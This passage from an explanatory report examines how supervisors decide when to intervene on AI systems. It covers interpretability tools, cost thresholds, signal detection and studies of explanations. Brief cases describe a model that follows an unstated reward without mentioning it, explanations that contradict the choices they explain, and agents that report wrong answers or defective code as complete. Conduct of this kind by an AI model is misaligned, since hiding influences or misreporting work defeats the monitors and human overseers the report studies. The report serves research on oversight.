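One experiment shows how such a tool might reveal an objective the model does not state. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number without the formula. The reward did appear in the translated activations. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation, converted the edited text back into activations and fed the difference into the model. The model gave odd numbers much more often, so the tool had probably identified something that influenced the choice.

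The tools can also help find where a behaviour came from. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. It still replied in Russian to one such message when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the mention of vodka probably wasn't the cause. The translations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

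The translations also contain many false details. When the model read a text about Korean history, one translation named a source that the text did not mention. Broad themes are more often right than specific claims, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring points in the text is more likely to be true. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these patterns only for claims about the text the model was reading, and nobody can check a claim about the model's aims as directly.

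Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are also tools for language models, so the invented routing policy would need its own, and nobody has shown that one would work.

### Ranking the evidence

The table puts the evidence in order of its independence from the system:

| Evidence, most independent first | What it can show | What it can miss |
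|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration records | Who changed what, and when | Whatever the policy learned by itself |
| Tests that change the named factor or compare two versions | Whether the factor or the version affects the choice | Differences that appear only in untested conditions |
| Comparison of the insides of two versions | Which parts changed and what they respond to | Whether the change matters in service |
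| Text translated from internal activity | Influences that the system does not state | Which of its details are false |
| The system's written reasoning | Reasons missing from the final explanation | Influences that the reasoning leaves out |
| The system's final explanation | A possible cause, in plain words | Many influences, including some in the reasoning |

Tests rank below records because the system produces the behaviour being tested, although the supervisor chooses the conditions and measures the result. Translated text ranks lower still because the model that writes it started as a copy of the system.

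Tests would rank first for what they can show about the objective, because only they measure how much energy a robot will use to save a minute. Records would rank near the bottom, because nobody logs a learned weight. But records take little effort to check and can quickly rule out a deliberate change, so it makes sense to look at them before running any tests.

Agreement between two kinds of evidence is stronger support for an explanation when they come from different sources. If a robot's reasoning and its final explanation both cite the roadworks as the reason it left the main street, they may share a mistake. The explanation would have much stronger support if the robot also returned to the main street when the supervisor removed the roadworks from the map.

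### Using an explanation that may be false

Since so many explanations omit what mattered, a supervisor might decide to ignore them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide evidence against doing so. They asked 18 language models to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted how the first model would judge a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

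gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% would be a gain of 25%, because it covers 5 of the 20 points left before 100%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations of its own answers contain information that an outsider lacks.

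Some explanations in the same experiments were badly wrong. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which contradicts the principle.

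The principle was still useful because it led to a prediction the researchers could test. The roadworks explanation is useful to the fleet's supervisor for the same reason, even if it is false. Of the hundreds of factors that might affect a route, it gives the supervisor one to change. If the robot still prefers the back street when the roadworks and all their effects are gone, its weight on lateness may have fallen below 0.8, or it may have become cautious about pedestrians. The supervisor can then use the earlier choice between a steep, empty street and a flat, crowded one to tell those two causes apart.

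## Deciding when to intervene

Even with good tests, the supervisor of the invented fleet will often have only a probability that the robots have drifted. Whether that probability is high enough to act on depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

### A threshold from two costs

Suppose that restoring last month's routing policy costs the company 4,000 dollars in engineers' time and lost learning, whether or not the robots have drifted. Uncorrected drift does 40,000 dollars of damage, and restoring the policy prevents all of it. A needless intervention then wastes 4,000 dollars, while failing to correct drift wastes 36,000, the damage minus the 4,000 the company would have spent to prevent it.

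If p is the probability of drift, leaving the robots alone wastes p × 36,000 on average, and intervening wastes (1 − p) × 4,000. Intervening is cheaper when

p × 36,000 > (1 − p) × 4,000

which rearranges to

p > (cost of needless intervention) ÷ (cost of needless intervention + cost of missed drift)

Here that is 4,000 ÷ 40,000, or 10%. If the probability of drift is 15%, the supervisor should restore the policy even though the robots have probably not drifted. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine.

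Elkan also warns against measuring the two costs from different starting points. A well-known German credit dataset lists a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although either refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of cash. The fleet's company would make a similar mistake if it counted a miss as the full 40,000 and ignored the cost of preventing the damage.

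Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) extends the rule to treatments that only partly work. If restoring the old policy would prevent half the damage, it would save 20,000, and the threshold would rise to 4,000 ÷ 20,000, or 20%. If the robots' goal was wrong from the start, the old policy has the same flaw and no probability justifies restoring it.

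Djulbegovic and colleagues also point out that the rule counts harm twice if doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent. A supervisor would make the same error by classifying a change as drift only when it did damage. For example, a weight of 0.85 on lateness is outside the approved range but may do the company very little harm.

### From evidence to a probability

The supervisor can start from the share of past alarms that turned out to be drift. Suppose that share is 5% in the invented fleet, and the only drift considered is a fall in the weight to 0.7. In the earlier test with a steep, empty street and a flat, crowded one, robots with that weight took the flat street on about 62% of runs, and robots with the approved weight took it on about 27%. Each run by the flat street therefore multiplies the odds of drift by 62 ÷ 27, or about 2.3. One such run raises the probability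 of drift from 5% to about 11%, just over the threshold, while one run by the steep street lowers it to less than 3%.

After the same result, drift is less probable when legitimate changes are more common. If the roadworks set off so many extra alarms that only 2% of all alarms came from drift, one run by the flat street would raise the probability of drift to only about 4.5%. Elkan proved a general formula for this adjustment, which assumes that only the base rate has changed.

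### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Supervisors who judge by experience rarely calculate a probability, but signal detection theory can still be used to analyse their decisions. As Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*, the theory represents all the evidence in a case as a single value on a scale. Cases with a signal tend to have higher values than cases without one, but the two groups overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the value exceeds a decision threshold, called the criterion.

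For the supervisor, drift is the signal. The hit rate is the share of drift cases in which they intervene, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate changes in which they intervene. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* works through an example with 80% hits and 40% false alarms, which gives 0.842 − (−0.253), or about 1.1.

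Supervisors who start catching less drift may have become worse at telling it from legitimate adaptation, or they may now require stronger evidence before intervening. Needless interventions (false alarms) become more common in the first case and less common in the second. Skinner and Giesbrecht apply this distinction to the well-known decline in performance when people watch for rare events, which appears within three minutes in one laboratory task. Researchers have usually attributed the decline to failing attention, but a stricter threshold for responding could also cause it. If false alarms were close to zero from the start, they cannot fall noticeably, so researchers cannot tell the two causes apart.

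### One thousand alarms

Suppose the invented fleet's monitoring software raises 1,000 alarms, of which 50 come from drift and 950 from legitimate adaptation. The table compares supervisors who have no explanations with supervisors who have one of two kinds:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Needless interventions | Missed drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | 380 | 10 |
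| Explanation that improves sensitivity | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 95 | 10 |
| Explanation that only makes supervisors more reluctant | 50% | 13.7% | 1.1 | 130 | 25 |

Both explanations greatly reduce needless interventions, and a company that counted nothing else might think them almost equally good. But supervisors with the second kind cannot tell drift from adaptation any better than before, and they miss 15 more cases of it. Whether that is an improvement depends on the cost of a miss:

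| | Total if a miss costs 36,000 | Total if a miss costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.88 million | 2.52 million |
| Explanation that improves sensitivity | 0.74 million | 1.38 million |
| Explanation that only makes supervisors more reluctant | 1.42 million | 3.02 million |

Intervening less readily avoids 250 needless interventions, which saves 1 million dollars, but it leads to 15 more misses. It therefore pays only if a miss costs less than about 67,000 dollars.

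At the lower cost, supervisors without explanations intervene too readily and do worse than if they had ignored every alarm, which would have cost 1.8 million. Only 40 of their 420 interventions (9.5%) are on actual drift, just under the 10% threshold.

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a formula for the best threshold. In the supervisor's terms, they should intervene when the evidence is at least β times as likely under drift as under legitimate adaptation, where

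β = (legitimate cases ÷ drift cases) × (cost of needless intervention ÷ cost of missed drift)

This gives a best β of about 2.1 if a miss costs 36,000 and 0.76 if it costs 100,000. The reluctant supervisors' rates correspond to a β of about 1.8, close to the best value for the lower cost, while the rates without explanations correspond to about 0.7, close to the best value for the higher cost.

A company that wants supervisors to be more reluctant to intervene can tell them to require more evidence. The fairest test of an explanation is therefore whether supervisors do better with it than with a well-chosen evidence threshold alone. At the lower cost, the explanation that improves sensitivity still saves an average of $680 per alarm over 1,000 alarms.

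These rates are invented, and real supervisors may instead intervene too little. Garlan (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, warns of overtrust because participants in Sukkerd and colleagues' experiment tended to agree with the robot when they had no explanation. Supervisors who do the same might need an explanation that makes them intervene more.

### How needless correction does harm

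A needless intervention can also make a stable process less stable. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel aimed at a mark on a table. Each marble lands a random distance from the mark. If the experimenter moves the funnel after every drop to cancel the latest error, the marbles scatter more widely than if the funnel stays still.

Call the random errors e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, each with variance σ². The first marble lands at e₁, so the experimenter moves the funnel to −e₁. The second lands at e₂ − e₁. To cancel that miss, the experimenter moves the funnel by e₁ − e₂, which takes it to −e₂, and the third marble lands at e₃ − e₂. From the second drop on, every landing point combines two independent errors:

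variance = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

If engineers in the invented fleet changed the robots' departure times every day to offset the previous day's deviation from the on-time target, the standard deviation of the on-time figure would rise from 1 percentage point to about 1.4. On the control chart described earlier, about one day in 30 would then fall outside the limits, instead of one in 370, and engineers would be tempted to make more corrections. Smaller corrections do less damage. Offsetting a fifth of each deviation would add only about 11% to the variance, and it would still gradually correct an average that was really off target.

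Correcting the robots by restoring a stored policy need not double anything, but it discards what they have learned. In the earlier example, where roadworks made going slowly the lower-cost choice, the company would incur one extra unit of cost on each such trip until the robots relearned the street.

Intervening also destroys evidence about whether the intervention was needed. If the supervisor restores the old policy a week before the roadworks end, deliveries will recover and the company may record a case of drift that never happened. Enough of these mistakes would inflate the 5% base rate and make later interventions seem better justified than they are. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) describes a plant operator who receives a warning that a pump is failing. The operator leaves the pump running, with a spare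 ready, to find out whether the warning was right. The company could likewise keep the new policy on a few robots on quiet, wide streets and restore the old one on the rest.

The supervisor's time matters too. If each intervention takes two hours, the supervisors without explanations spend 840 hours on their 420 interventions, while those with the better explanation spend 270. Herrmann argues that permanent suspicion of a system adds work and lowers the joint performance of people and machines.

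### Responses between waiting and stopping

Besides doing nothing or restoring the old policy, the supervisor can investigate further. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can order a test. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base the decision on the result.

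Suppose a set of route tests costs the invented fleet's company 500 dollars, detects 90% of drift and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate changes. Testing first then costs, on average,

500 + p × 10% × 36,000 + (1 − p) × 5% × 4,000

This option costs the least when the probability of drift is between about 2% and 45%. At the base rate of 5%, it costs 870 per alarm, compared with 1,800 for ignoring the alarm and 3,800 for restoring the policy at once.

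The calculation assumes that waiting for the test results does no harm. If drift would do more than $25,600 of damage during testing, testing first would never be the cheapest choice, whatever the probability. The supervisor can reduce that damage by limiting what the robots may do while the tests run.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's autonomy along six dimensions. A supervisor could reduce autonomy along several of them, including the range of actions the system may take, its authority to commit to them and the tightness of its guardrails. For the fleet, the supervisor could keep robots off pavements less than three metres wide, require approval for new detours or raise the minimum distance from pedestrians to 1.5 metres. Dai and colleagues would let autonomy expand only where each safeguard has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance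 and a named person for staff to escalate the problem to.

| Response | In the invented fleet | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence | Run the route tests and request explanations | Waiting is safe and the result could change the decision |
| Narrow authority | Keep robots on wide pavements | Someone could be hurt before the cause is known |
| Revert | Restore the approved policy | Drift is likely and the old policy does not share the flaw |
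| Stop | Bring the robots to a safe place and suspend deliveries | Serious harm is possible and narrower limits would not prevent it |

When a constraint protects people, the supervisor should act before working out the cause. Robots that pass pedestrians at 60 centimetres are dangerous whether learning or a narrower pavement led them to do it, and the approved baseline forbids it in either case. Average performance is a poor guide to such risks. Dai and colleagues cite a recall that a US regulator disclosed in December 2025 over a software fault that could make Waymo's driverless cars pass stopped school buses. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance in the middle of a crossing, so the company needs to decide beforehand where its robots should stop.

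Herrmann defines an intervention as temporary, with the system resuming by itself after a set time or event. In one example, a driver pauses a self-parking car until a group of small children has passed. This works when the danger passes by itself, but a changed objective will still be there when the system resumes. Eide and Holt propose that only a human review may restore a robot's authority, which is safer when drift is suspected.

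### When an explanation is worth the delay

An explanation also takes time to read, and meanwhile either the system waits or possible drift continues. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, model this trade-off for a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack (a deliberate flood of traffic). An operator may have expertise that the software lacks, but explaining the situation delays the response. The method treats an explanation as an optional step in the system's plan and calculates whether including it raises the expected benefit. According to Garlan and Schmerl (2020), in *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security*, whether it does depends on how capable the operator is and on the resources needed to generate the explanation.

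A companion paper, *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020), covers a supervisor who watches the system and steps in when a decision looks questionable. It describes each explanation by its content, effect and cost, and the costs include the possibility of bad human judgment. Garlan and Schmerl's later summary (2022) reports an evaluation on a realistic industrial control system.

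In its simplest form, the condition is that

(expected loss without the explanation) − (expected loss with it) > cost of the delay

For the invented fleet, the better explanation saves 680 dollars per alarm compared with a well-chosen threshold. If each minute of delay costs 50 dollars, the explanation is worth reading when it takes less than about 13 minutes. It has no value when it could not change the decision, for example because the supervisor is already almost certain that the robots have drifted. To use this rule, a company has to measure, with real people, how much an explanation improves its supervisors' judgment.

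### Explaining an agent to the person who can take over

Sometimes the person supervising a system has no time to read an explanation before acting. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) models a person who can take over from an agent at any step, as a driver takes over from a self-driving car. Each takeover lasts h steps and costs c, so it is worthwhile if the person's better decisions gain more than c. If a remote operator in the invented fleet takes over a robot for ten minutes at a cost of 20 dollars, the operator has to save more than 2 dollars a minute to justify the takeover.

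To decide when to intervene, a person needs to anticipate what the agent will do. Menkes and colleagues therefore show people a few recorded episodes beforehand, using software that looks for a small set that represents the agent's policy well. In the version they tested for takeovers, the software trains a simple classifier on each candidate set and measures how well the classifier predicts the agent's actions in other situations.

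This measure does not match the purpose exactly, because it gives poor driving that poses little danger as much weight as dangerous situations. Menkes and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes for no reason on an empty road, which is hardly worth a takeover.

A study with 160 participants used a simulated car that drove well in three lanes and badly in the leftmost one, where it could only accelerate or only slow down. Each participant watched five episodes, from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take over. Participants who had watched the high-scoring set made statistically significantly better choices (p = 0.02).

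Because participants had to pick exactly one scene from each pair, their general readiness to intervene could not affect the result. The result therefore suggests better sensitivity, but it cannot show whether the episodes would reduce unnecessary interventions by someone who is free to leave the car alone. Every group in the study also saw episodes, and the car's policy never changed. A company whose fleet learns daily would have to keep replacing the recordings.

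In an earlier pilot, participants tried to recognise an agent from its recorded episodes. If these included a collision, they tended to pick an agent that crashed, whatever its speed or lane changes. Recordings that include a crash could therefore make supervisors quicker to intervene without making them better at judging when they should.

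## What experiments show about explanations and intervention

Supervisors who cannot see why a system acted seem likely to interrupt it too often. A proper test would compare people with and without explanations, include both sound and faulty system behaviour, and count both unnecessary and missed interventions. Most experiments do only part of this, and several measure trust or attention instead of intervention.

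### A missing alert and needless calls for help

In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people monitor simulated fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles for 15 minutes per fleet. The vehicles stopped from time to time, and participants had to assign any vehicle they thought was stuck to another operator. For each vehicle they saw a video, a timer, a short message giving the reason for the stop, and a coloured border.

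The border normally turned amber once a vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. Participants had learned that amber meant the stop was probably temporary. In each session, the researchers left out this alert for one vehicle's last stop. The vehicle needed help in half of these stops.

Bogg and Birrell found that participants called for help more often without the alert, both when a vehicle needed help (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002). They had expected participants to overlook more stuck vehicles. Hits and false alarms both rise when people lower their decision threshold, but sensitivity may also have changed, and the study did not calculate it.

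This is the most direct support for the claim, but the researchers removed an alert and left the messages explaining each stop on the screen. Participants had also learned that a green border meant a moving vehicle. A stationary vehicle whose border stayed green may therefore have looked faulty, which would make calling for help sensible.

Participants usually followed the messages, calling for help 92% of the time when the vehicle requested it and not calling 94% of the time when it made no request. Bogg and Birrell suggest that vehicles should confirm when they are performing as expected and send no message when their self-assessment is uncertain. That would work only if the self-assessment is right.

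The chance of intervention also rose with the length of the stop, with a correlation of 0.83. Stops for passengers to get in or out lasted 45 seconds on average and accounted for 54% of all needless calls for help, while stops for pedestrians lasted 12 seconds and accounted for 6%. One participant described starting to suspect a malfunction as time passed without further information. Bogg and Birrell attribute this partly to a general preference for action, but they did not test that explanation. Participants also faced no penalty for calling for help, so they had little reason to wait.

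In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training, over about 2,000 attempts at three tasks. They tended to take over when the robot was making little progress, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices intervened early, whereas more experienced operators waited until the robot met an obstacle. Neither result depended on removing an explanation, so slow progress and inexperience may be enough to cause needless intervention.

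In the invented fleet, a supervisor who responds mainly to delay would interrupt the wrong robot. They would step in when a robot looks stalled because it is obeying its constraint and waiting for a metre of clearance, but not when one keeps moving by squeezing past people at 60 centimetres.

### Willingness to leave a robot alone

Supervisors can also waste effort by watching a robot too closely, even if they never interrupt it. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, measured this with 60 people who played the video game Snake while a small robot crossed a patterned map. Participants had to press a button whenever the robot entered a certain type of square. Half also learned that the robot's program was supposed to avoid those squares.

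Each participant saw three runs of about a minute. One run had no error, one had an early error and one had a late error. The researchers counted key presses and lost games in 20-second windows, assuming that people who watched the robot more would play worse.

The explanation had no overall effect on play. On the first two maps, participants who received it pressed more keys and lost fewer games, but the difference was gone by the third map. The change across maps was statistically significant (p = 0.045 for key presses and 0.014 for lost games), although the comparisons on individual maps were not. Everyone saw the maps in the same order, so the difference may have faded because of the maps themselves or because participants grew more familiar with the robot.

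Participants with the explanation played better and reported errors just as quickly as the others. But the button for reporting errors only made a computer beep, and the robot carried on. The experiment therefore measured how people divided their attention, not whether they would have stopped a robot needlessly.

The explanation stated a constraint, that the robot was supposed to avoid the squares. In the questionnaire, people who knew this rated malfunction clearly higher after an error than people did after an error-free run. Without the explanation, ratings after an error fell in between and did not differ reliably from either. Knowing the approved limit may have helped people recognise a breach as a fault. A supervisor could get the same help from a written baseline, without any explanation from the robot.

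### Explanations that people like

*Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, Avgousti's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared spoken and written explanations in a virtual-reality car. Half of the 36 participants heard short explanations from the car, such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead," and the other half read them. Participants could press one button to make the car more cautious and another to override what it was doing.

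Neither trust (p = 0.47) nor button presses (p = 0.52) differed significantly between the groups. Participants who heard the explanations pressed the buttons about one more time on average, with a 95% confidence interval from two fewer to four more. That interval is too wide to show that the two forms work equally well.

Avgousti recorded button presses only in the final drive, when everyone had explanations, so the thesis cannot show how often people would intervene without them. Even with explanations, participants pressed the buttons about seven times on average during a ten-minute drive with five events, all of which the car was designed to handle by itself. People who were more comfortable with automation pressed less often (r = −0.35).

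Of the 36 participants, 32 found the drive with both buttons and explanations the least uncomfortable. However, that drive always came last, after they had practised with the buttons. Liking an explanation also does not show that it improves decisions. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system also found explanations useful when they compared possible manoeuvres, but reported more work.

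*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a more encouraging pattern. Participants could correct the intermediate features, or "concepts", that a model used to reach a prediction. Over time, lay participants made fewer corrections when the model had the concepts right but kept making about two per case when it had them wrong, which is consistent with growing sensitivity. In one group of experts, corrections fell at first and then recovered, apparently because participants used them to find out how the model worked. Some interventions that look needless may therefore be attempts to learn about the model.

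### Forecasts that planners overrode

Field records show how often people override software when real money is involved. Companies commonly use software to forecast demand for each product, and their planners then raise or lower the forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies.

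The planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. Planners often had information that the software lacked, such as plans for a promotion. Large adjustments tended to help, but small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were also much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, found that three manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts, while a retailer adjusted 8% and 14% of its weekly forecasts in two product groups. About a third of all adjustments went in the wrong direction, which always makes a forecast worse. At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the median error from 21% to 43%, and smaller upward adjustments went in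 the right direction only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

These planners could have improved their results by requiring stronger evidence before making small changes. In signal detection terms, their threshold for small overrides was too low. They had some justification for adjusting readily, however, because at the retailer, repeating the last period's sales gave a better forecast than the software did.

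The companies' records contain no comparison between planners with and without explanations. Better information does not always stop people from intervening too much, however. In a 1995 laboratory experiment by Lim and O'Connor, which Fildes and colleagues mention, people kept making harmful adjustments even though a display showed that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

### Errors that people missed

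Explanations may also make people accept work they should reject. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could read its record of every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed.

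The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so the formats may not account for the whole difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but an agent with a sensible plan can still carry out individual steps incorrectly.

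For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record and linked each requirement to its evidence. Each of 12 new participants judged eight finished tasks, four with the old display and four with the new one. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which is a difference of two answers out of 48. The paper's percentages and average ratings imply the counts in the first two rows of this table:

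| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that participants rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught no more errors in total with the new display. The whole gain came from two fewer needless rejections. This fits the claim that better explanations reduce over-intervention, but two answers are far too few to establish it. The time saving could also be due to chance. The increase in misplaced confidence was larger, and its confidence interval barely excluded zero.

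The display's design may be part of the problem. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete received a green tick. Supervisors of the invented fleet would face the same danger if a dashboard marked the one-metre constraint as satisfied because the robot reported that it was.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. Each person completed six short Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that a failed check revealed, and in two it had a silent defect, which the available checks did not catch. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions.

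Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Time spent on a task was a better indicator of success, at 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not.

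Participants rarely failed because they had done no checking. They went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these extra checks could not have revealed the defect:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
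| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects through more general checks or by editing the code directly. In one task, the agent ignored refunds when calculating a customer's balance. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this. Like the earlier route tests, a test with a charge and an equal refund would distinguish a correct system from a faulty one, because only the correct system would return a balance of zero.

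The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second half of the study, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. They made better use of their checks but did not check more often. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is based on only six people. The measure also counts only the defects people fixed, so it does not distinguish better judgment from suspicion of everything.

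Neither set of studies followed people over months of supervision. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI erodes the skills needed for oversight, and that repeated permission requests lead people to stop reading what they approve. If this is right, hour-long experiments with attentive volunteers underestimate how much supervisors miss.

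### Language models that reject sound work

The clearest measurements of sensitivity and threshold come from an experiment in which all the overseers were language models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations made by another AI system. They analysed 4,551 judgments on 19 requests, each with several criteria, such as low prices and good service. Half of the recommendations met every criterion and half violated one. When a recommendation violated a criterion, the overseer always had a customer review that revealed it.

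The researchers varied whether the "procedural trace", an account of the steps the first system had supposedly taken, was absent, short or detailed. The most elaborate version also included a claim that the system had specifically verified a criterion, which was false when the recommendation was faulty. They also varied whether each review was labeled with the restaurant it described.

Many people worry that a confident trace will persuade an overseer to let errors through. This did not happen. The overseers rejected at least 99% of faulty recommendations at every level of detail. But as the traces became more elaborate, three of the five models rejected many more correct recommendations:

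| Overseer | Correct work rejected, reviews unlabelled: no trace → most elaborate | Same, reviews labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | No significant rise |

The two Claude models, which the paper classes as frontier models, changed little by comparison, and their increases in false rejections were not statistically significant even with unlabelled reviews. Across all five models with unlabelled reviews, false rejections rose from 39% to 60% while estimated sensitivity stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7, so the threshold for rejection had fallen. The models missed so few errors that the sensitivity estimates depend on a handful of judgments, but the rise in false rejections is clear.

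When reviews had no labels, about 60% of the overseers' rejections of correct work occurred because they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated this problem. But even with labels, the three susceptible models rejected more correct work as the traces became more detailed. They often treated a criterion as failed when no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

The traces always gave reasons for the recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, so they contained no evidence of whether it was correct. An ideal overseer would have ignored them. Supervisors of the invented fleet would have the same problem if every robot reported the roadworks as the reason for its detours.

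Chen and colleagues calculated that with equal numbers of correct and faulty recommendations, a detailed trace is worth including only if a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. In the invented fleet, only 50 of 1,000 alarms come from drift, so at the same error rates the trace would add about 200 needless interventions and prevent less than one miss. It would be worth including only if a miss did about 285 times as much harm as a needless intervention.

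A company could not rely on the overseer's confidence to filter out these mistakes. Qwen3-Next-80B reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it. By contrast, Gemma 3 27B's reported confidence was about 16 points lower when it was wrong.

These results are evidence against the claim about missing explanations, since overseers with no trace rejected correct work least often, or nearly so. Chen and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, and people may react differently. But the results are directly relevant to a company that uses a language model to screen alarms before they reach a supervisor.

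### What the studies measured

| Study | Compared explanation with none? | Main measures | Separated sensitivity from threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogg and Birrell | No, only an alert with its absence | Intervention rate | Partly, because needed and needless interventions both rose |
| Rosenthal and Carter | Yes | Trust, attention to another task | No |
| Avgousti | No, voice with text | Trust, button presses | No |
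| Fildes and colleagues | No | Accuracy before and after overrides | No |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | No, one display with another | Accuracy, time, confidence | Possible in principle, but with too few answers |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | No | Defects fixed, confidence, behaviour | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Correct and false rejections | Yes, for language models only |

Trust is a poor substitute for the other measures. In Rosenthal and Carter's experiment, the explanation changed how people played on the early maps but had no clear effect on their ratings of trust. In Avgousti's experiment, people who reported more trust pressed the buttons only slightly less often, and the relationship was not statistically significant.

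The best evidence about human sensitivity comes from an experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, in which people judged a robot's route against a price list. The results given earlier imply that trade-off explanations raised sensitivity from about 0.3 to 1.9, while the share of all plans that people rejected rose only from 38% to 43%.

That result partly supports the claim, because people rejected about three times as many suitable plans when they had no explanation. But they also accepted more unsuitable plans, which a general tendency to intervene would not explain. Their main difficulty was telling suitable plans from unsuitable ones.

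Participants in these studies judged whether a vehicle was stuck, a sales forecast was too low, an answer was wrong or a route matched a set of prices. None of the studies asked them to tell legitimate adaptation from drift.

### The missing experiment

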